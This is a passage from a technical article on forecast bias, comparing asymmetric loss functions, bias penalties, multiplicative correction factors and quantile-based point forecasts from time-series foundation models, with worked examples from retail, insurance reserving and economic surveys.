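Economists can often see that an institution's forecasts are biased, but not what its errors cost. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) use the forecasts to estimate the asymmetry that would make them optimal.

If the forecaster minimises the pinball loss, the share of forecasts that were too high is an estimate of τ. If the forecaster minimises a squared error with different weights for the two directions, the estimate is

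$$\hat{\tau}=\frac{\text{sum of over-forecasts}}{\text{sum of all absolute errors}}$$

The asymmetry an economist infers from a planner's forecasts depends on which loss the economist assumes. If the planner always forecasts 12 for the shop, the over-forecasts total 40 units and the under-forecasts total 20. Under the squared loss, τ is 40/60, so under-forecasts appear to count twice as much as over-forecasts. Under the pinball loss, any τ from 0.70 to 0.80 fits the same forecasts, including 0.75, which corresponds to the true 3-to-1 ratio.

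Some τ can always explain a single average error, so the method also tests whether the same τ fits under different conditions. It uses information the forecaster had at the time, such as the previous error or the latest change in the forecast. If the errors imply that over-forecasts cost more after a strong quarter than after a weak one, no single τ can explain them. The test then rejects the hypothesis that the forecaster was rational, that is, made the best use of this information given their costs.

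Elliott and colleagues applied the method to IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. Once they allowed for asymmetric loss, they rarely rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were rational.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied forecasts of US output growth by 108 participants in a quarterly survey of professional forecasters, each with at least 20 forecasts. Of these participants, 90 under-forecast growth on average. Tests that assumed symmetric squared loss rejected rationality at the 5% level for between 19 and 56 forecasters, depending on the information used. When the tests allowed for asymmetric loss, most versions rejected rationality for about 5% of forecasters, as many as expected by chance. Most estimates of τ were between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, an over-forecast of growth counts one and a half times as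 much as an under-forecast of the same size.

### Can any bias be excused?

Critics can object that a flexible enough loss function can justify any forecast. Elliott and colleagues answer that one τ has to fit several conditions at once, and that the asymmetry they found is modest. The explanation would be hard to believe if fitting the survey forecasts had required weighting over-forecasts fifty times as heavily as under-forecasts.

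Their first answer is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, a test on a few dozen forecasts will often miss a real failure to use information. They also calculate that deliberate and unwanted bias can offset each other so well that the usual test almost never detects an unwanted bias of 3.5 standard errors.

Other limits may remain even with more data of the same kind. Grolmusz (2023) describes a "serious identification problem" in estimating the asymmetry parameter. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, show that the same τ-quantile is the optimal forecast under a family of loss functions, so an economist cannot tell from the forecasts which of them a forecaster uses. For example, the pinball loss gives the same optimal forecast whether it measures errors in sales or in the logarithm of sales, so the economist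 might recover τ but still not know whether the forecaster cares about units or percentages.

Lieli and Stinchcombe, in *On the recoverability of forecasters' preferences*, find that identifying a forecaster's loss function depends critically on how much the predictive distribution varies. Christoffersen and Diebold's result suggests why. If $s$ is always 10, a forecast that is always 6.7 units too high could reflect 3-to-1 costs or a constant mistake. If $s$ sometimes rises to 20, a cost-based bias should double in those periods, so a bias that stays at 6.7 is hard to defend as a response to costs.

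The best answer to the objection is evidence about costs that doesn't come from the forecasts themselves, because without it an estimated τ describes a bias but doesn't justify it. Amazon has such evidence in its records of overtime and cancelled routes. For economic forecasters, Elliott and colleagues call for data on the cost of errors of each sign and size. In a second survey, which identifies forecasters' employers, tests of symmetric loss and rationality led to rejections at the 10% level for six of 15 forecasters in banking, one of 12 in industry and none of six academics, who presumably have less reason to prefer one kind of error. These groups are so small that the differences are only suggestive.

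### Biasing the forecast or adding safety stock

Even when the costs are known, forecasters disagree about where to add the margin. One approach is to issue an unbiased forecast and add the margin when placing the order. *Post-Experiment Decisions* (2026) does this for a company that has tested a change, such as a promotion, and has to order stock to match its effect on demand. The order is expected demand plus a margin of $s\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. A new estimate of the promotion's effect changes expected demand but not the margin, because the model assumes that the promotion doesn't affect the spread of demand.

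The alternative is to treat the forecast as the order. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares forecasting models in a simulator that orders exactly the point forecast, with no separate safety stock, so any safety margin has to be in the forecast itself. If shortages cost more than surpluses, a model that forecasts too high can beat one that predicts the mean correctly. The ranking then depends partly on whether each model's bias happens to suit the costs. This is also why Chin and colleagues found a weaker conflict between accuracy and service once every method had its own safety margin.

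Keeping the margin separate from the forecast makes more sense when several people use the same forecast. A finance department that estimates revenue needs the mean, while the warehouse and the staffing manager may need different quantiles. Forecasts without margins can also be summed correctly. Suppose four shops have independent demand, each with a mean of 100 and an $s$ of 10. At 3-to-1 costs, their biased forecasts sum to 427. A central warehouse with the same costs needs only 413.5, because high demand in one shop often coincides with low demand in another. The simulator in *Beyond Accuracy* orders the sum of the shops' forecasts for the warehouse, so it would overstock the warehouse if those forecasts contained a margin.

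Biasing the forecast works well when the forecast is used for a single decision with known costs, as at Amazon's stations. A model trained on the pinball loss can also learn a margin that varies with the season or the weather, without assuming that errors are normally distributed. A separate margin can vary too. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues found that the spread of errors depended on the level of the forecast for 47% of the consumer-goods company's products. Their method estimates this relationship for each product, whereas the company's own rule raised the safety stock in proportion to the forecast for every product.

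The two departments may each add the margin. With a mean of 100, an $s$ of 10 and 3-to-1 costs, a forecaster who accounts for the costs will forecast 106.7. If a stock planner takes this for an unbiased forecast and adds another 6.7, the shop orders 113.5. Its expected cost is then $15.1 a week, compared with $12.7 for the correct order and $16.0 for no margin at all. The second margin therefore removes about three quarters of the benefit of the first.

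The error can grow further when the planner calculates the safety stock from past errors, because the classic formula assumes that errors average zero. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues cite earlier work showing that too high a forecast can inflate stock twice, once directly and again because the formula treats the bias as random variation. In the example, the typical error around zero is 12.1 instead of 10, which raises the safety stock from 6.7 to 8.1 and the order to 114.9.

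Their solution is to fit the whole distribution of past errors without forcing its average to zero. In a simulation of the company's operations in 2025, the new method reduced average stock by 9.9% with no statistically significant fall in the share of units delivered, although weeks without any shortage became slightly less common. The method also changed how the company handled correlated errors and varying uncertainty, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the way it treated bias.

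A simple version of the same idea is to set the margin to the τ-quantile of past forecast errors. If the forecaster already issues 106.7, the errors have a mean of −6.7 and a 0.75-quantile of zero, so the planner adds nothing. This works only while the forecaster keeps forecasting the same way. If the forecaster switched to issuing the mean and the planner kept the margin at zero, the shop would order 100 units and run short in half of all weeks.

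## Correcting bias by other means

Tuning τ works poorly when one model forecasts very different series or when most sales figures are zero. A team can instead train on another loss, add a penalty for bias, rescale the finished forecasts, or forecast the whole distribution and take the number it needs from that.

### Changing the loss

Squared error is the obvious choice for a team that only wants an unbiased forecast. The mean minimises it for every distribution, including those with many zeros, and it has no setting to tune. But a few very large outcomes can dominate the fit.

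Titova forecast the daily volatility of the S&P 500 index and three large US stocks between 2001 and 2014. Fitting the model directly to volatility gave an MSE 3% to 82% higher than fitting a similar model to the logarithm of volatility, converting the forecasts back, and multiplying them by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. Both versions are meant to forecast the mean. Shocks to volatility tend to be proportional to its level, so the logarithmic version also describes volatility better, and the loss is probably not the only reason for the gap.

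To shift forecasts deliberately, a team can use asymmetric squared error, which weights squared under-forecasts by τ and squared over-forecasts by 1 − τ. The τ-expectile minimizes the expected loss. At τ = 0.75, the shop's quantile is 12, but its expectile is 13.4, the forecast at which total over-forecasts are three times total under-forecasts. The two busiest weeks are 17.1 units above this forecast in total, and the other eight are 51.4 units below it.

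Any least-squares program that accepts weights can find an expectile. Starting from the mean of 10, the analyst gives a weight of 0.75 to the weeks with sales above 10 and 0.25 to the rest. The weighted mean is 13.25. Only two weeks have sales above 13.25, so the analyst reassigns the weights using that cutoff and gets 13.43. Repeating the step gives 13.43 again, so that is the expectile.

Expectiles are particularly useful for intermittent demand. For the product that sells nothing on 60% of days and 5 units on the others, the pinball forecast jumps from 0 to 5 as τ passes 0.6. The expectile is

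$$\hat{y}=\frac{2\tau}{0.6-0.2\,\tau}$$

which is 2 units at τ = 0.5, the true mean, and 2.5 at τ = 0.6. A planner can therefore add a small margin to the mean, which no quantile allows here. Asymmetric squared error is also the better choice when a shortage of 20 units costs much more than twice as much as a shortage of 10.

In Titova's simulations, fitting autoregressions (models that forecast a series from its own past values) directly under the asymmetric loss generally worked better than fitting a standard model first and shifting its forecasts afterwards. The exception was series whose volatility changed strongly over time.

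The linex loss penalises large errors in one direction even more heavily:

$$L(y,\hat{y})=e^{a(y-\hat{y})}-a\,(y-\hat{y})-1$$

If $a$ is positive, the loss grows roughly exponentially with the size of an under-forecast and roughly linearly with the size of an over-forecast. A negative $a$ reverses this. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives the optimal forecast, which has a simple form for normally distributed outcomes:

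$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{a}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{aY}\right]=\mu+\frac{a\,s^2}{2}$$

The linex margin is proportional to the variance, whereas the pinball margin is proportional to the standard deviation, $s$. With $a$ = 0.135 and $s$ = 10, the linex margin is 6.7 units, the same as the pinball margin at τ = 0.75. When $s$ doubles to 20, the pinball margin rises to 13.5 and the linex margin to 27. When $s$ falls to 5, the pinball margin falls to 3.4 and the linex margin to 1.7.

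Linex makes sense when a large shortfall does far more harm, relative to its size, than a small one. But $a$ depends on the unit of measurement, so the same value won't suit products whose demand differs in scale. For a product with an $s$ of 100, an $a$ of 0.135 would add a margin of 675 units.

Linex can also remove the bias that comes from converting forecasts of a logarithm back to the original units. Suppose a model is trained on linex with $a$ = 1 to forecast the logarithm of sales. In terms of sales, this is the Bregman loss based on $y/\hat{y}$, whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is the mean, so the converted forecasts need no further correction. In Titova's volatility data, this method had an MSE 1% to 3% lower than the usual correction of multiplying by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ when each model was fitted to 200 days, but 1% to 5% higher with 1,000 days. In simulations, it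 did best when the errors on the logarithmic scale were skewed to the left, and it was numerically unstable when they had heavy tails.

Helgerth and Christmann (2026), in *Ratio-based Loss Functions*, survey losses that depend on the ratio of the forecast to the actual value, and propose a few new ones. They give the example of a child who weighs 8 kg but whose measured weight is 10 kg. A dose based on that measurement would be 25% too high, while the same 2 kg error may not matter for a man of 80 kg. With $r=\hat{y}/y$, one of their losses is

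$$r^{\alpha}+r^{-\alpha}-2$$

It is "ratio-symmetric", meaning that forecasts of half and double the actual value have the same loss. This does not make the forecast unbiased. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

$$\hat{y}=\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^{\alpha}]}{\mathbb{E}[Y^{-\alpha}]}\right)^{1/(2\alpha)}$$

At $\alpha$ = 1, this is the geometric mean of the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean, or 8.5 units for the shop. For a lognormal outcome, it is the median at every $\alpha$, so forecasts are 12% below the mean when $\sigma$ is 0.5, as they are under the log accuracy ratio. Forecasting the mean does minimize the expected Bregman loss, but that loss is not ratio-symmetric.

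Helgerth and Christmann focus on mathematical properties such as convexity, which makes it easier for a training algorithm to find the best fit. Their example loss is convex if the model outputs the logarithm of the forecast and outcomes can take any positive value. Adding a constant to the numerator and denominator of the ratio would help with values near zero, but the loss could then not be convex. These losses therefore suit strictly positive quantities such as prices or weights better than daily sales.

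The table compares the losses on the shop's ten weeks, and again with 124 units instead of 24 in the best week.

| Loss | Best forecast | Best forecast if the best week had 124 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 10 | 20 |
| Bregman loss based on $y/\hat{y}$ | 10 | 20 |
| Ratio-symmetric, $\alpha$ = 1 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Pinball, τ = 0.75 | 12 | 12 |
| Asymmetric squared error, τ = 0.75 | 13.4 | 37.3 |
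| Linex, $a$ = 0.1 | 12.6 | 101 |

One unusual week raises the linex forecast from 12.6 to 101. Anyone who uses linex or asymmetric squared error has to check extreme values first, especially for data-entry mistakes.

### Penalising average bias

A team can also keep absolute error and add a penalty for the average error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|+\lambda\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)\right|$$

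Suppose demand is right-skewed, so the mean is above the median. Raising a forecast that is below the mean changes the expected MAE at a rate of $2F(\hat{y})-1$ and reduces the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. Over many periods, the best constant forecast is therefore the lower of the mean and the $(1+\lambda)/2$-quantile. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the forecast moves from the median to the 0.55-quantile at most. With $\lambda = 1$, it always reaches the mean.

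The VN1 forecasting competition used this kind of score with $\lambda$ = 1. More than 250 people and teams took part in September and October 2024, forecasting 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. The organiser, Nicolas Vandeput, gives the formula in an article in the journal Foresight (2025):

$$\text{Score}=\frac{\sum|y-\hat{y}|}{\sum y}+\frac{\left|\sum(y-\hat{y})\right|}{\sum y}$$

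Both sums run over all products, locations and weeks. The first term is wMAPE and the second is the size of the total bias. For the shop, the forecast of 6 scores 48% + 40% = 88%, while the forecast of 10 scores 52%. Always forecasting zero scores 200%, so a forecaster using this metric would not choose it for intermittent demand.

The winning entry scored 46.4%. A forecast that repeated the last observed sales scored 50.7% and came twelfth, while a 12-week moving average scored 80.5%. The moving average included the high sales at the end of the year, so it over-forecast the following months, an error that counts in both terms of the score.

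The weakness of the formula is that it adds up the errors before taking the absolute value, so an over-forecast of one product can cancel an under-forecast of another. Suppose product A sells nothing on 60% of days and 5 units on the others, and product B has normally distributed sales with a mean of 100 and an $s$ of 10. Two pairs of forecasts have no total bias:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Sum of the two MAEs | Bias of the total | Sum of the two absolute biases |
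|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 102 | 10.1 | 0 | 4 |

The second pair scores better, but it leaves the shop with no stock of A and two spare units of B. Adding 2 units to the forecast for B, the steady product, corrects the total and raises the MAE by less than adding them to A's forecast would.

In general, when the total is predictable, this score is lowest if every forecast is the same quantile of its own distribution, with τ chosen to make the total unbiased. A pooled penalty therefore has the same flaw as a single τ for many series. For three products whose sales are lognormal with mean 100 and $\sigma$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, that τ is about 0.58, which makes the first two forecasts a little over 1% too high and the third 3% too low.

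Taking absolute values before averaging over the region prevents this. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which evaluates a weather model that forecasts several weeks ahead, averages the errors in each grid cell, takes the absolute value, and then averages over the region. A warm bias in one place therefore doesn't cancel a cold bias in another. A retailer could do the same for each product or shop.

Estimating each product's bias separately requires long series, though. With 13 weeks of independent, normally distributed errors, even an unbiased forecast has an average absolute bias of 0.22$s$. A strong penalty on each product's bias would push the model to fit that noise. A penalty in training also does not guarantee low bias on new data, as the grid study's limit on over-forecasting showed.

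A pooled penalty works well for choosing between finished models when the total matters, as with a company's revenue or warehouse space. For stock decisions on individual products, squared error is simpler and rewards forecasting each product's mean.

### Correcting after training

The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone and multiplies its forecasts by a constant:

$$\hat{y}_t^{\,\text{corrected}}=k\,\hat{y}_t,\qquad k=\frac{\sum y_t}{\sum\hat{y}_t}$$

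The sums cover training or validation data. The corrected forecasts add up to total sales in that period, so the method targets the mean in aggregate, but it doesn't improve the forecasts relative to each other. It suits a model whose forecasts are too low by roughly the same percentage everywhere.

Richman and Wüthrich (2026), in *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving*, use such a factor to correct bias from early stopping. Modellers often stop training a neural network before it reaches the lowest training loss, because further training would make it fit noise. If a network with a linear output reached the minimum of squared error, its training errors would sum to zero, but they might not if training stopped early. Richman and Wüthrich's networks use an exponential output to keep forecasts positive. Full training would only make the sum of $\hat{y}_t(y_t-\hat{y}_t)$ zero for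 these networks, so their errors might still not sum to zero.

The networks predict the final cost of individual insurance claims, which the insurer needs to estimate how much it still has to pay. Each of the four networks covers one stage of a claim's development and is trained partly on the predictions of the one before. A bias in the first could therefore spread to the rest, so Richman and Wüthrich correct each network before training the next. They also average ten corrected versions of each network, trained from different random starting points.

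The method was tested on old claims whose final costs are known. The table shows the amounts still to be paid, by year of the accident. Claims from year 1 had no further payments to predict.

| Year | Accident insurance, actual | Forecast | Difference | Liability insurance, actual | Forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 353 | 173 | −51% | 361 | 761 | +111% |
| 3 | 1,017 | 1,262 | +24% | 3,233 | 1,743 | −46% |
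| 4 | 3,102 | 3,290 | +6% | 3,287 | 2,963 | −10% |
| 5 | 15,263 | 14,712 | −4% | 4,613 | 4,038 | −12% |
| Total | 19,735 | 19,437 | −1.5% | 11,494 | 9,505 | −17% |

The estimated total for accident insurance is very close to the true amount, partly because errors in different years cancel. The estimate for year 2 is only half the true amount. The factor balances the final cost of the claims, and the insurer had already paid most of that cost for the older years, so a small error in the final cost can be a large share of the amount left to pay.

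For liability insurance, the forecast is still 17% too low after correction. Two claims in year 3 turned out to be very expensive and account for 1,874 of the payments, almost the whole shortfall. A factor based on past totals can't correct for such claims. Chain-ladder, the standard actuarial method, did worse on both datasets, with totals 4% and 25% too low.

Richman and Wüthrich also checked whether bias had spread from network to network. They retrained the accident-insurance networks with the true final costs in place of earlier predictions, and the total was 1.9% too low instead of 1.5%. Little bias had therefore spread. But they give no results for uncorrected networks, and they say more research is needed to prove that the correction works.

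A correction factor is specific to the model it was estimated for. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* reports the factors for one Amazon device in one region, where the models forecast transformed sales. A boosted model built from linear functions needed a factor of 1.27 to 1.29, but one built from decision trees needed only 1.07. If the errors were lognormal, $\sigma$ would be about 0.7 for the linear model and 0.37 for the tree model, so the tree model would have about half the uncertainty and need about a quarter of the correction. Keeping the linear model's factor after switching to trees would have made forecasts about 20% too high.

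Factors also fail when conditions change between the period used to estimate them and the period they correct. For example, someone who tested VN1's moving average on the last three months of 2023 would probably have found it too low, because sales rose towards the end of the year, and would have chosen a factor above 1. But from January the moving average was too high, and the factor would have increased the error. Estimating the factor from the same season in earlier years would avoid this mistake.

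Even in stable conditions, the estimate of bias is noisy. If a team corrects future forecasts by the average past error, the expected MSE falls by the square of the true bias and rises by the square of the estimate's standard error. The correction therefore helps only if the true bias is larger than the estimate's standard error. For the shop's forecast of 6, the estimated bias is 4 units and its standard error is 2.2, so a correction is probably worthwhile.

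Titova's volatility forecasts show the same trade-off. Leaving the forecasts uncorrected gave an MSE 2% to 4% lower than multiplying by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ with 200 days of data, but 1% to 5% higher with 1,000 days. A team with little data can reduce the noise by applying only part of the correction, such as a factor of 1.05 when the estimate is 1.10.

A written rule of this kind is usually safer than adjusting forecasts by hand. In the same issue of Foresight, Paul Goodwin describes a study of about 147,000 company demand forecasts in which forecasters often made adjustments based on irrelevant information. These adjustments significantly reduced accuracy, especially when they raised the forecast.

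Estimation error can distort comparisons between corrected and uncorrected forecasts. Quaini (2026), in *Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts*, shows that when models are trained on one loss and judged by another, this error can produce false evidence that one model is better, even on new data. The expected loss is flat around the best parameters if the two losses match, so small estimation errors hardly affect it, but it has a slope there if the losses differ, and the same errors then shift the result directly. Quaini adjusts the test to remove this effect. In simulations, the adjustment made false findings much less common, while bootstrapping the ordinary losses did not achieve the same improvement.

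### Forecasting the whole distribution

The methods so far each produce a single forecast, so a team that needs several would have to train or correct several models. It can instead train one model to forecast many quantiles, usually by averaging the pinball loss over all of them, and calculate each forecast from those quantiles. If the predictive distribution is lognormal with a median of 100 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, the finance department would use the mean, 113. A warehouse for which underforecasting costs three times as much per unit as overforecasting would use the 0.75-quantile, 140, and someone judged by MAPE would use 78.

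The mean is the average of all the quantiles:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y]=\int_0^1 q_\tau\,d\tau$$

where $q_\tau$ is the τ-quantile. For other losses, the analyst can treat evenly spaced quantiles as equally likely outcomes and look for the number with the lowest average loss.

Recent foundation models, which forecast series they were never trained on, work this way. Chronos-2, which Amazon released in October 2025, produces 21 quantiles, according to *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026): 19 evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95, plus 0.01 and 0.99 to describe the tails better. An example on Amazon's *Chronos-2* model page requests only the 0.1-, 0.5- and 0.9-quantiles. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, introduced Google's TimesFM-3 as a model for forecasting several related series at once. As noted earlier, it uses the median of its nine quantiles, which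 is at index 4, counting from zero, according to Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* model page.

Since these medians add up to too little in right-skewed data, averaging the available quantiles is better, but the result depends on how well they cover the upper tail. For a lognormal outcome with exactly correct quantiles, the forecasts compare with the mean as follows:

| Point forecast | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
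|---|---|---|
| Median | −11.8% | −39.3% |
| Average of the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 | −5.0% | −19.3% |
| Average of the 0.1-, 0.5- and 0.9-quantiles | +0.7% | −1.3% |
| Chronos-2's 21 quantiles, weighted by their spacing | 0.0% | −0.4% |

Weighting by spacing gives each quantile a weight equal to the share of probability closest to it. For Chronos-2, this share is 3% for the 0.01 and 0.99 levels, 4.5% for 0.05 and 0.95, and 5% for the others.

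The nine-quantile average is too low because it leaves out the highest outcomes. The three-quantile average does better only because it gives a third of the weight to the 0.9-quantile, which happens to make up for the missing tail. It would be too high for a product that sells 5 units on 15% of days and nothing on the rest. The three quantiles would be 0, 0 and 5, and their average of 1.67 is more than twice the true mean of 0.75.

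The standard benchmarks give developers little reason to report the mean. *Chronos-2* (2026) ranks models by a scaled pinball loss, on which Chronos-2 has a skill score of 47.3% and TimesFM-2.5, an earlier Google model, has 42.3%. The paper evaluates point forecasts with MASE, which is minimized by forecasting the median. A model can lead both rankings without anyone checking whether its point forecasts add up to the right total.

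*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) explains that the original Chronos divides the range of possible values into bins and learns the probability of each bin with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use to predict the next word. It then draws future values at random from these probabilities, one period at a time. Averaging many draws estimates the mean directly. The default bins only cover values up to about 15 times the average size of past values, so the model can't represent more extreme ones.

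Drawing whole sequences also helps with forecasting totals. A shop that restocks once a month needs a quantile of the month's total sales, which depends on whether busy days tend to come together. Separate quantiles for each day do not contain that information. Adding up the sales in each simulated month and taking the quantile of those totals gives the shop the number it needs, provided the model has learned how the days are related.

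In economics, Chi and colleagues forecast the full distribution of the unemployment rate and likewise use its median as their point forecast. They evaluate this forecast by both absolute and squared error. They find that the risk of bad outcomes varies much more over time than the chance of good ones. The distance between the median and the mean is therefore likely to vary too, so a fixed correction would not suit every period.

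Forecasting the whole distribution is the best option when several people need different numbers, or when costs change often, because nobody has to retrain the model. Its main drawback is that more of the distribution has to be right, including the tails, where data are scarce. Very rare demand is the hardest case. If a spare part sells 20 units on 5% of days and nothing on the others, it sells 1 unit a day on average, but all nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 are zero, and so is their average. Chronos-2's extra 0.99 quantile would capture some of that demand, but the weighted average would still be only about 0.6 units. A model trained on squared error avoids this underestimate because it estimates the mean directly.
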